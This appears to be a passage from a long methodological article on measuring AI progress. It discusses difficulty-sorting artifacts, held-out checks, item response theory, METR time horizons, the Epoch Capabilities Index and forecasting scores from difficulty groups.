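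This example again uses forty uninformed models, of which ten are small, twenty medium and ten large. Each model has a favourite option on every question. Small and large models give their favourite a probability of 0.30, and medium models give theirs 0.60. Each model splits the remaining probability evenly among the other three options. The researcher sorts the questions by their average TC Brier score (0 is best), as Wu and Lo did. In the first case below, every model picks its favourites independently, and in the second, all forty have the same favourites.

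| Model size | All questions | Independent: hardest tenth | Independent: easiest tenth | Shared: hardest tenth | Shared: easiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.56 | −0.59 | −0.49 |
| Medium | −0.60 | −0.70 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.16 |
| Large | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.56 | −0.59 | −0.49 |

In both cases, the hard group follows a U-shaped curve, the easy group follows an inverted U, and the average barely changes. The gap between the groups widens as the models become more confident in their guesses and narrows as they become less confident.

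Independent guesses are enough to produce the pattern. The medium models' scores vary most from question to question, because a confident guess scores very well when right and very badly when wrong. Their scores therefore largely determine which questions end up in the extreme groups, and luck distorts their scores most in those groups.

A new medium-sized model with independent favourites would score −0.60 in every group, and both shapes would disappear, whereas a new model that shared the others' favourites would reproduce both shapes. Testing the groups on other models can therefore reveal a pattern caused by one model's luck, but not one caused by habits that all the models share.

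### Does this explain Wu and Lo's curves?

Wu and Lo sorted questions by the average score of the models below the emergence threshold and then plotted those same models' scores, so the sorting itself could have created the pattern. This concern comes from their design, not from an analysis of their data. A brief search found no published reanalysis that tests it.

Some evidence supports the objection. The models below the MMLU threshold score close to chance on average, and sorting questions by results is least reliable at that level. The study's easiest group also includes an obscure question about a 1935 opinion poll. A small language model is unlikely to know the answer, so the question more plausibly ranks as easy because the models happened to guess correctly. It is only one of roughly 1,400 questions in its group, so it shows that such questions can get in but doesn't show that they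 are common.

Regression to the mean alone can't explain the pattern. It would produce a step at the threshold, because only models below the threshold were used to sort the items, but the opposing trends that Wu and Lo report are among those models. The objection therefore depends on changes in confidence, which nobody has measured across the full set of models.

Accuracy in the hardest groups is also too low for independent guessing. Wu and Lo's plots show it near zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing. With eight independent guessers, about a tenth of questions would get no correct answers, so luck alone could bring accuracy in the hardest group to zero. With 20 guessers, accuracy on the hardest tenth would still average about 9%. Wu and Lo very probably had more than eight models below the MMLU threshold, since those models include the whole Pythia family and small models from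 other families. The near-zero accuracy therefore suggests that many of the models chose the same wrong options.

They may have done so because some wrong options are tempting, which is Wu and Lo's explanation, or because they share a habit unrelated to the question, such as preferring the letter A.

Wu and Lo's three control tasks also count against the objection, since the same sorting produced no paired U and inverted U there. But the steady improvement on those tasks suggests that the smaller models already answer many of the items better than chance. Their results would then depend less on luck, and sorting would distort them little. A stronger control would be a test on which all the models perform at chance, such as questions about invented people.

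Sorting questions by the same results that are plotted probably exaggerates the distance between the ten MMLU curves. The near-zero accuracy makes it unlikely that independent luck produced all of that distance. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from tempting wrong options and how much from habits the models share.

### A procedure for testing the split

The following checks use the response matrix and don't require testing any new models. The last part of step 4 also needs the probabilities the models gave to each option.

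1. Sort the items with one half of the models and plot the other half. Put whole model families in one half or the other, because related models tend to make the same mistakes, and make sure that both halves cover the full range of compute. Then swap the halves and repeat.
2. If there are too few models to divide, leave out one model at a time. Sort the items by the results of all the others, and score the omitted model on the groups.
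3. Repeat the analysis with external difficulty labels, if the benchmark has them, since the models' luck can't affect those.
4. Simulate a world without the effect. Shuffle each model's results across the items, so that its accuracy stays the same but no item is harder than another, then sort and plot as before. Do this 1,000 times to see how large a pattern luck alone produces. Then run a second simulation that keeps the models' real option probabilities and gives every question a randomly chosen correct answer.

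In the example of forty guessing models, every group would score 25% under the first check. Sorting with fewer models puts more items in the wrong group. These errors only draw the curves closer together, so they can hide a real difference between groups but can't create a false one.

The second simulation in step 4 covers a case that the first three checks may miss. A random answer key removes all knowledge of the correct answers but leaves the models' confidence and shared favourites unchanged. If the curves below the threshold still show a U and an inverted U of about the same size, then confidence and shared favourites are enough to explain the shapes. The simulation doesn't show why the models share favourites. Finding that out would require shuffling the options and running the models again.

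Ravikiran and Vohra's study provides a worked example of step 2. They measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the prompt attributes a wrong one to some source, such as a subject expert. To see whether this happens more on hard questions, they defined the difficulty of item i for model m as

d = share of the other models that answered item i correctly without the misleading claim

With four models, d can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. An item counted as easy if d was above 0.75, meaning all three other models got it right, and hard if d was below 0.25, meaning all three got it wrong. On English questions, models switched to the suggested wrong answer in 6.6% of easy cases and 27.8% of hard ones, though the confidence interval for the hard cases is wide, from 13.9% to 41.7%.

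Excluding the model's own answer from the difficulty score was essential here because Ravikiran and Vohra count only questions that the model answered correctly at first. With that answer included, at least one of the four models would have been right on every counted question, so d would have been at least 0.25 and the hard group would have been empty.

Leaving out one model at a time gives each model its own set of groups, which can distort a scaling curve. For the smallest of four models, the easy items are those that the three larger ones all solve. For the largest, they are those that the three smaller ones all solve, which are easier on the whole, so a curve through these scores would rise partly because the items change. Dividing the models into halves avoids this, since every model on the chart is then scored on the same groups.

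### A held-out split in practice

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a successful check. The researchers tested 26 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on four benchmarks of high-resolution images. The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The researchers also varied the image size, which changes how many tokens represent the image. They counted each pairing of a question with a series of related models as one case, and averaged its accuracy over model sizes and image sizes. They called a case easy if this average was above 90%, scaling-bound if it was between 20% and 90%, and ceiling-bound if it was below 20%. Of the 19,890 cases, 20.0% were easy, 49.4% were scaling-bound and 30.7% were ceiling-bound.

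A case could fall into the lowest group through bad luck, so they reassigned the groups using half of the combinations of model and image size and measured performance on the other half. The ranges cover the five series, and a doubling means twice the product of the number of parameters in the language part of the model and the number of image tokens.

| Group, assigned on one half | Accuracy on the other half | Gain per doubling, in points |
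|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.28–96.56% | 0.62–1.47 |
| Scaling-bound | 50.53–54.79% | 3.13–4.55 |
| Ceiling-bound | 7.08–8.85% | 0.13–1.24 |

If luck had produced the groups, all three would have had about the same accuracy on the other half. Instead, the lowest group stayed below 9% and hardly improved with scale.

The two halves are not fully independent, because the same model can appear in both with different image sizes. In the InternVL series, changing the size often has little effect, since the number of image tiles stays the same across the whole range from 224 to 2,048 pixels for 70.2% of questions. The split therefore removes the effect of luck on a single answer, but a particular model's quirks can still affect both halves. A comparison across series is more convincing. Of the questions that all five series answered, 17.95% were ceiling-bound in every one. If each series had an independent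 30.7% chance of failing a question in this way, the figure would be about 0.3%.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for cases that stay wrong and barely respond to scale, meaning that the probability of the correct answer was low at the highest compute and changed very little along the way. Of the 1,268 cases that qualified on one half of the data, 98.2% were again hard at high compute on the other half, but only 824 (65.0%) qualified again. Difficulty therefore replicated far more reliably than the flatness of the curve. An apparent jump is a claim about the shape of a curve, so a researcher should check that the shape replicates and not only the ranking of the groups.

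### Benchmarks made of questions that models failed

Benchmark developers sometimes keep a test hard by running candidate items on current models and including only those the models fail. The benchmark then has no easy group to offset bad luck on the hard items, so selection can lower the total score as well.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind. In its grammar test, models judge whether a sentence in one of 30 languages contains an error. Professional linguists wrote candidate sentences, and a program tested each one on five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. A sentence qualified only if at least two of the five misjudged it. Other linguists then checked the qualifying sentences, and the developers chose the 100 hardest valid ones for each language.

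An invented example shows how such a rule can produce a false leap later on. Suppose each of the five models judges 80% of candidate sentences correctly, and their mistakes are independent. About 26% of the sentences are misjudged by two or more models, and on those the five models average only 55%. A sixth model with the same overall accuracy, whose mistakes are also independent, would score 80% on them. If it came out a year later, it would seem to have gained 25 points. If all six models made exactly the same mistakes, the new one would do as badly as the rest and there would be no leap.

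This argument about later models is not in the M-GATE paper, but Burkert and colleagues measured the bias it depends on. They score models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect judgements and 0 for chance. For each model family on the panel, they recalculated the scores using only sentences that had qualified without that family's results. Relative to the other models' scores, Meta's rose by 0.11, and DeepSeek's and xAI's by 0.07 each. These shifts are large, given that the best MCC of any model on the full test was only 0.36.

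The bias also affected models related to those on the panel. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 did not help choose the sentences, but Grok 4.1 Fast did, which lowered the other two models' scores. This is why step 1 keeps model families together. Google's models gained only 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01, both less than the margin of error of about 0.03 to 0.04 on a single model's score. Those two families lead the grammar ranking, so the low scores at the top reflect how hard the sentences are, not how the developers selected them.

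If a chart of M-GATE scores by release date had older models from Meta, DeepSeek or xAI and newer ones from a family outside the panel, some of the rise would therefore come from the selection rule. Running the older models again would not reveal this, because at the test's main setting a model gives nearly the same answer every time and would fail the same sentences again. The comparison has to use sentences that qualified without the older models' results, as in Burkert and colleagues' check.

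### When pooled calibration is not circular

Most applications of item response theory estimate item difficulty and model ability from the same response matrix, which sounds just as circular as sorting and plotting the same results. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, reply to this charge. They tested 12 commercial models on 3,773 four-option questions in biology and chemistry to estimate how much knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons each model reveals. They set the difficulty of every item from p, the share of the 12 models that answered it correctly:

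b = ln[(1 − p) / (p − 0.25)]

With these difficulties fixed, they estimated each model's ability from its own answers. They defend this by arguing that the difficulties only set the scale, while the ability estimate depends on which items that model got right. They add that two models with the same total score can receive different ability estimates because the items differ in difficulty.

That last point holds for their statistical model only because it includes a guessing level of 25%. Under the plain Rasch model, two AI models with the same total on the same items always get the same ability estimate. With guessing, a correct answer on a hard item counts for less because it may well be luck. For an AI model of ability 0, a correct answer on an item of difficulty −2 carries nearly three times the weight of one on an item of difficulty 2.

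The defence holds when the aim is to rank models. Each of the 12 models contributes only a twelfth of an item's pass rate, and errors in the difficulties largely average out over thousands of items that every model answered. Jin and colleagues checked this by leaving out one model at a time and recalculating the difficulties. The order of the models hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.99 for biology and 1.00 for chemistry.

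Jin and colleagues don't limit their argument to ranking models, but it fails when items are grouped by difficulty. Suppose all 12 models guess on a set of equally hard items. On about 65% of the items, three or fewer models are right, so p, the share of models that are right, is at or below 0.25 and the formula breaks down. Jin and colleagues then set p to 0.251, which gives a difficulty of 6.6. If four models happen to be right, the difficulty is 2.1, and if five are, it is 1.3. Equally hard items therefore end up far apart on the scale. This barely affects the ranking, since the same difficulties apply to every model. But if someone grouped the items by these values and plotted the same 12 models on each group, scores on the "hard" items would be low simply because those items were classed as hard for their low scores. Checking that the ranking stays the same when one model is left out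 can't detect this problem. The researcher has to score the omitted model on each group separately.

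## Testing whether hard items gained more than general ability predicts

Suppose a researcher has sorted the items in a way that luck can't distort and finds that newer models gained most on the hard group. The gain could come entirely from a level change, which is a rise in general ability that raises the odds of success on every item. It could also include a shape change, which is an extra gain on items of one difficulty. The group curves alone don't show whether there was a shape change, because a level change also produces unequal gains in percentage points.

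The next example uses the Rasch model, in which the probability of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. Ability rises by two units at each step.

| Rise in ability | Easy items (difficulty 0) | Medium items (difficulty 3) | Hard items (difficulty 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | +38 points | +22 points | +2 points |
| 2 to 4 | +10 points | +46 points | +10 points |
| 4 to 6 | +2 points | +22 points | +38 points |

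The fastest gains move from the easy group to the medium group and then to the hard one, even though each step multiplies the odds of success on every item by the same factor, about 7.4. This happens because scores on the easy items near their maximum as scores on the hard items start to rise from their minimum. Showing that progress has shifted to hard tasks therefore requires first working out what gains a single rising ability would have produced.

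### Two ways to put progress in one number

Most accounts of AI progress use a single number for each model. One of the best known is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it through the time that human experts need for a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve has the same form as the 2PL model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

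P(success) = σ(a(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

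The other number is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes with the method of Ho and colleagues, who fit an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. As on the Rasch scale, the zero is arbitrary. So is the size of the unit, because doubling every C and D and halving the slopes changes no prediction. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a scale, and as *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174.

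The two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their original scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on that scale, which corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times as long. But both measures describe only a model's overall level, so neither can show a change in how success varies with difficulty.

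### METR's tasks, split by length

*CurveShift*, published in August 2026, looks for a change in shape behind these levels. Its first dataset, from METR, covers about 33 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models released in November 2025. The researchers grouped the tasks by how long they take people and split the models by release date at September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering.

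The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose per year in each period. The fourth column gives the yearly rise that a Rasch model with a single rising ability predicts for the later period.

| Human time | Before September 2024 | After | Rasch prediction for after | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 | −14.3 |
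| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 | −6.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 | −1.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 | +1.4 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 | +8.1 |

The fastest gains moved from tasks of 1 to 4 minutes to tasks of 15 to 60 minutes. The Rasch model also puts the fastest gains at 15 to 60 minutes, and its estimate of 38.8 points is close to the actual 37. *CurveShift* concludes that most of the apparent shift comes from floor and ceiling effects rather than from a new kind of progress that favours longer tasks.

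That is a fair conclusion about where the gains peaked, but the prediction is less accurate elsewhere. Tasks of 1 to 4 minutes gained 17 points a year instead of the predicted 31.3, the largest error in the table. Tasks of more than four hours gained 21 instead of 12.9. Apart from the shortest tasks, which had almost no room to improve, the errors rise steadily from −14.3 to +8.1 as the tasks get longer. A shape change would produce errors in this direction, but so would short tasks having lower discrimination than long ones, which the Rasch model doesn't allow for.

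### A test that holds general ability fixed

To measure an extra gain on hard items, *CurveShift* adds one term to the Rasch model:

log odds of success = θ − b + δ × post × hard

"Post" is 1 for models released from September 2024 on and 0 for earlier ones. "Hard" is 1 for hard items and 0 for the rest. δ is the newer models' extra gain on hard items, measured in logits (log odds). If δ is zero, the newer models do as well on hard items as their general ability predicts. Exam designers use similar tests, called differential item functioning analyses, to find questions that favour one group of students over another of equal ability.

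The researchers don't estimate everything at once. Their procedure has these steps:

1. Estimate each model's ability from the easy and medium items only.
2. Freeze these abilities, so that good results on hard items can't raise them.
3. Fix the discrimination of the hard items, α, at a chosen value. A value of 1 means that they respond to ability as strongly as the other items do.
4. On the hard items alone, fit log odds = α × θ + c + δ × post, where c is a separate constant for each item that reflects how easy it is.
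5. Repeat with other values of α and report how δ changes.

For example, suppose an older model has a frozen ability of 0, a newer one has 2, and a hard item has c = −3. With α = 1, the predicted log odds are −3 and −1, so the models should solve the item 5% and 27% of the time. If newer models with an ability of 2 actually solve it 35% of the time, their log odds are −0.62, and δ is −0.62 − (−1) = 0.38.

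### Why a free 2PL fit fails

Fitting a full 2PL model together with δ would let the data determine the discrimination, but it would be difficult to separate steeper hard items from an extra gain after September 2024. Steeper hard items would give abler models a larger advantage, an extra gain would give newer models a larger advantage, and the newer models are mostly the abler ones.

*CurveShift*'s own estimates from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench illustrate the trade-off. Before a small correction, δ is 1.36 when α is 0.55, 0.78 when α is 0.83, and 0.45 when α is 1.00. These values lie almost exactly on a straight line:

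δ ≈ 2.47 − 2.02α

One would expect this if the newer models had about 2 units more ability on average and did about 2.5 logits better on hard problems. Many pairs of α and δ make α × 2 + δ equal about 2.5. For example, δ is 0.45 if α is 1, and zero if α is 1.22. Differences in ability within each period give some information about α, but too little to choose between such pairs. When the researchers fitted both freely, δ came out positive or negative depending on the starting values they used.

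At α = 1, the rise in general ability accounts for about 2 of the 2.5 logits gained on hard problems, leaving an extra gain of about 0.5 logits.

Another shortcut is to fit a 2PL model without δ and look for hard items on which newer models beat the prediction. *CurveShift* tested this on simulated data with a true extra gain of 0.5 logits, and the method found only 0.016. The fit had accounted for the rest by giving newer models higher abilities and hard items lower difficulties and steeper curves. An analyst who used this method would get an estimate near zero with a narrow margin of error, and would wrongly conclude that there was no shape change.

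### The result on LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench contains 1,055 programming problems, of which 322 are easy, 383 medium and 350 hard. Its difficulty labels come from the contests, which rules out the selection effects described earlier. The researchers used results for 66 models, counting different settings of the same model separately. Of these, 52 date from September 2024 or later.

With α = 1, the extra gain on hard problems was +0.40 logits, which would raise the success rate on a typical hard problem from about 18% to 25%. When the researchers ran the whole procedure on simulated data with no true effect, it returned about +0.08, because errors in the frozen abilities carry over into the last step. The +0.40 figure includes a correction for this bias.

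To estimate the uncertainty, they redrew the data at random 1,500 times and repeated the analysis each time. They redrew it in several ways because results on the same problem, or from the same developer, are not independent.

| What they redrew | Number available | 95% interval for δ |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,055 | 0.16 to 0.67 |
| Contests | about 100 | 0.11 to 0.70 |
| Models | 66 | 0.09 to 0.60 |
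| Model families (uncorrected) | 11 | −0.25 to 0.73 |

The first three rows suggest that the gain would also appear on new problems, in new contests and with new models from the same developers. In percentage terms, the interval for models runs from about 19% to 29%, compared with a starting point of 18%. The interval in the last row includes zero, so the data don't establish that a new developer's models would show the gain.

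The effect appears separately in problems from two contest websites, but is larger on Codeforces (+0.79) than on AtCoder (+0.30). Giving newer models more attempts does not by itself explain the effect, because older models solved only 7.0% of hard problems within ten attempts (3.8% per attempt), while newer models solved 27.6% in a single attempt.

### How firm the extra gain is

Much of the effect comes from OpenAI's 18 entries. Without them, the uncorrected estimate drops from 0.45 to 0.15, whereas leaving out any other family keeps it between 0.44 and 0.55. *CurveShift* attributes much of this drop to differences between families. But when the researchers compared older and newer models only within the same family, the extra gain still fell from 0.52 to 0.19 without OpenAI, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.51. The evidence for an extra gain is good for OpenAI's models and weak for the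 others.

Setting α = 1 may also be less conservative than *CurveShift* suggests. The paper calls it conservative because it estimates the hard problems' discrimination at 0.83, which would make the extra gain 0.74. But in one of its simulations, the same kind of fit returned 0.83 when the true value was 1, so α = 1 could be close to the best guess. The extra gain would disappear if the true discrimination were 1.22.

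The extra gain on hard problems also depends on which problems are used to measure general ability. The uncorrected extra gain is 0.32 using medium problems alone and 0.72 using easy problems alone. This may be because medium problems also gained more than easy ones, but occasional lapses, such as timeouts and truncated answers, could produce the same difference.

Suppose a model would solve an easy problem 99% of the time but loses 3% of its attempts to lapses. It then scores 96%, and a logistic fit underestimates its ability by about 1.4 units. On a medium problem that it would otherwise solve 80% of the time, the same lapses lower the estimate by only 0.14 units. The strongest models' results on hard problems would then look better than their measured ability predicts, even without any shape change. Researchers could check for this by refitting the data with a ceiling below 100%, as in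 the 4PL model described earlier.

Even if the extra gain is real, its cause is unclear. Models released after September 2024 differ from earlier ones in training, size and how long they reason before answering. The gain also fits a gradual trend better than a single step, because moving the cutoff from about May 2024 to January 2025 raises the uncorrected estimate from 0.20 to 0.67. The researchers tried many versions of the analysis before settling on this one, so they advise against relying on its very small p-values.

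### Newer models run on newer agent software

The LiveCodeBench result concerns short, fully specified problems. Repeating the test on METR's data would extend it to long tasks, but METR tests each model together with a scaffold, or harness, which is a program that lets the model run commands, read files and try again after an error. *CurveShift* cites earlier research which found that the choice of scaffold can affect scores as much as the choice of model.

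Over time, developers and evaluators improve scaffolds, the software around a model, and they usually run new models with new scaffolds. Suppose an old model with an old scaffold solves 10% of hard tasks and a new model with a new scaffold solves 40%. To tell how much of the 30-point gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold, a researcher needs results for the old model with the new scaffold or the new model with the old one. If nobody ran either combination, statistical methods can't separate the two effects.

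METR's data on the hardest tasks have almost exactly this gap. When *CurveShift* kept only results from one scaffold that spans both periods, a single newer model remained, and it wasn't a reasoning model. Epoch AI describes a more uniform setup, in which METR uses the same scaffold for most models and a slightly modified version for o1 and o1-preview. If the versions differ that little, the problem is smaller than *CurveShift* suggests, but it isn't possible to tell from the data how much smaller.

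The extra gain on METR's hard tasks is 9.0 percentage points a year and statistically significant, while on SWE-bench Verified it is 2.3 points a year and not significant. Either figure could come from better models, better scaffolds (the software around the model) or both. LiveCodeBench avoids this ambiguity because its models write solutions from the problem statement without a scaffold.

Few other benchmarks are suitable for this test, which needs human difficulty labels and results on each item from both older and newer models run without a scaffold. The researchers tried MathArena, which collects results on mathematics contests, but each of its 2025 contests had at most two models from before September 2024. Adding more older models now is difficult because companies have withdrawn the leading ones from that period.

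### Did general ability speed up?

A level change can be gradual or sudden. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They measured how well each curve predicted the following months, then added the next result and repeated this.

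On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that its tasks are unusual, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change.

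The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train models in them. The acceleration may therefore not extend to work that is harder to grade.

There is also evidence that improvement has sped up more recently. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the ECI, METR found the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

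### The problem of unequal units

The claim that progress is 1.9 times as fast compares points gained recently with points gained earlier, so it assumes that a point represents the same amount of improvement in both cases. Lizka (2026) argued in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores lack units of equal size, and Lewis (2026) extended the argument to every common measure of AI capability in *General capability*.

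Gregory Lewis compares these measures with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, so we can tell whether a room is warming faster than before. The scale doesn't need a true zero for this, and the answer would be the same in Fahrenheit. But if some degrees were larger than others, a steady rise in temperature could look like an acceleration. Lewis argues that AI measures usually let us tell which of two models is better, but not by how much.

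The apparent size of a gain in time horizon depends on the scale used. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. Measured in minutes, the 426-minute increase was larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but measured in doublings, it was about 1.3, one step among many. Lewis finds the first reading absurd and notes that, on METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points of total score. The same results therefore look exponential in minutes and roughly linear in points.

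The estimates at the top of the curve are also very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the interval for Opus 4.6 was as wide as 5 to 66 hours because METR's tests had too few tasks that were hard enough. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described this set of tasks as nearly saturated. Part of any recent bend in the curve could therefore be noise.

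The units of the ECI come from the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% takes two. A different curve would give different gaps. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with cutoffs at 0% and 100%, which fitted their data about as well. He accepts that the choice of curve alone mostly affects small details, such as the gap between two similar models.

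He is more concerned about changes in the benchmarks themselves. In his analysis, benchmarks released from 2024 on have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. Many of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, so it can allow for steeper benchmarks, but only if all their curves have the same basic S-shape. It also can't fully allow for a change in the subjects tested, because it describes each model with a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that uses images, so adding more programming benchmarks could raise their ECI scores without any change in the models.

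Something similar may have happened to the time horizon. METR's task set combines very short software actions with longer tasks. Like the long answers discussed earlier, the longer tasks require many correct steps in a row, which may give them higher discrimination. If so, steady progress will seem to speed up when models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. Lewis points out that the total score starts to rise faster at about 25%, near where the short tasks end. Unequal discrimination could also explain why the Rasch model predicted too much progress on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes.

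If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon are not independent evidence of an acceleration in 2024, because the same change in the tests affected both. But he calls his evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be steeper, and the index may correctly account for this, in which case the acceleration is real.

His objection therefore weakens claims about the size of an acceleration rather than disproving them. For METR's factor of 1.9 to reflect no acceleration, a point gained since October 2025 would have to represent only about half as much progress as an earlier point. The index alone cannot rule this out. That would require a measure with natural units, such as money or time saved. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, but a model's economic effects also depend on how quickly people adopt it.

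### What the objection does to a test of shape

Whether hard tasks gained "more" also depends on the units. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for the company's agents on research tasks in March and October 2026. The last three columns express the same gains in different ways.

| Human time | March | October | Gain in points | Ratio | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
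| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 2.7 | 1.28 |

The shorter tasks gained slightly more in points, but the longer ones gained more in ratios and logits. *CurveShift* measures the extra gain in logits, so its figure of 0.40 depends on the logistic curve and could be larger or smaller with another curve.

One check in *CurveShift* largely avoids this difficulty. It groups models with similar results on easy and medium problems, then compares older and newer models within each group on the hard problems. If two models are equally good on the easier problems, there is no difference in level to subtract, and it doesn't matter whether the units of ability are equal. The newer models' odds of solving a hard problem were 1.84 times those of the older ones. But older and newer models overlap only at the lower levels of ability, so the check leaves out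 the strongest reasoning models, which contribute most to the estimate of 0.40.

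## Forecasting scores from difficulty groups

To forecast a large model's score, researchers usually test a series of smaller models, fit an S-shaped curve to their scores and extend it. If the small models all score near zero, very different curves fit those scores equally well. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fits such a curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics contest. The curve predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

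Scores above zero don't guarantee a good forecast either. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on predicting task performance from training loss. A linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and small changes in the experimental setting could change the trend completely. One possible reason is that a benchmark mixes questions that improve at different scales, which suggests forecasting each difficulty group separately.

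OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early forecast of this kind, which the company registered before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems of HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, and divided the rest into six groups by the results of smaller models. For a group of problems, it fitted

−(mean of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

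The mean logarithm of the pass rates differs from the benchmark score. If a model solves one problem every time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 50.5%, but the mean logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 10%. To predict the ordinary score, a forecaster needs a way to combine the group results into a score for the whole benchmark, including its hardest questions.

### Slice-and-Sandwich

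Wu and Lo based their method on the finding that easy and hard questions can follow opposite curves below the emergence threshold. Slice-and-Sandwich uses only models below the threshold and has five steps:

1. Sort the questions by difficulty as in the earlier analysis, but into three equal groups instead of ten.
2. Plot the TC Brier scores, which run from −1 (worst) to 0 (best), against log compute M. Fit a polynomial of degree 5 to the easy group and one of degree 2 to the hard group.
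3. Extend both curves past the threshold and take their average as the forecast for the whole benchmark. The middle group gets no curve of its own.
4. Fit a straight line that converts the small models' TC Brier scores into accuracy, and apply it to the forecast.
5. Add a constant so that the average predicted accuracy of the small models equals their average true accuracy.

Suppose the easy curve predicts a score of −0.30 for a large model and the hard curve predicts −0.60. The average is −0.45. If the conversion line is accuracy = 0.95 + 1.25 × score and the constant is zero, the forecast is about 39%. A model that guesses scores −0.56, which converts to 25%.

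Averaging the outer groups is exact only if the middle group lies halfway between them. Otherwise the benchmark forecast is off by a third of the middle group's distance from the midpoint, which is usually a small error. The fitted curves can introduce larger errors. Wu and Lo report that the hard curve tends to be too low and the easy curve too high, so these errors partly cancel in the average.

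They compared the method with an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy and presented the results as plots without error figures. On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich forecast the coming rise, which the S-curve missed. On arithmetic, the S-curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. On analogical similarity, the S-curve was flat, while Slice-and-Sandwich forecast a rise that was somewhat too large.

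The forecasts depend more on the polynomials than on the number of groups:

| Setting | Worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Degree for easy questions | 3 and 5 | 7, and 3 on Persian-QA |
| Degree for hard questions | 2 | 4 and 6 |
| Number of groups | 3, 5 and 7 | none |
| Highest compute used for fitting | most of the cutoffs tried | M = 1.3 on MMLU with degree 5 |

High-degree polynomials are risky here because small errors grow quickly outside the range of the data. An error of 0.01 in the coefficient of M⁵ changes that term by 0.08 at M = 1.5 and by 0.98 at M = 2.5, which is nearly the full range of the score. Within the fitted range, other coefficients can offset such an error, so it may not be visible in the fit to the small models.

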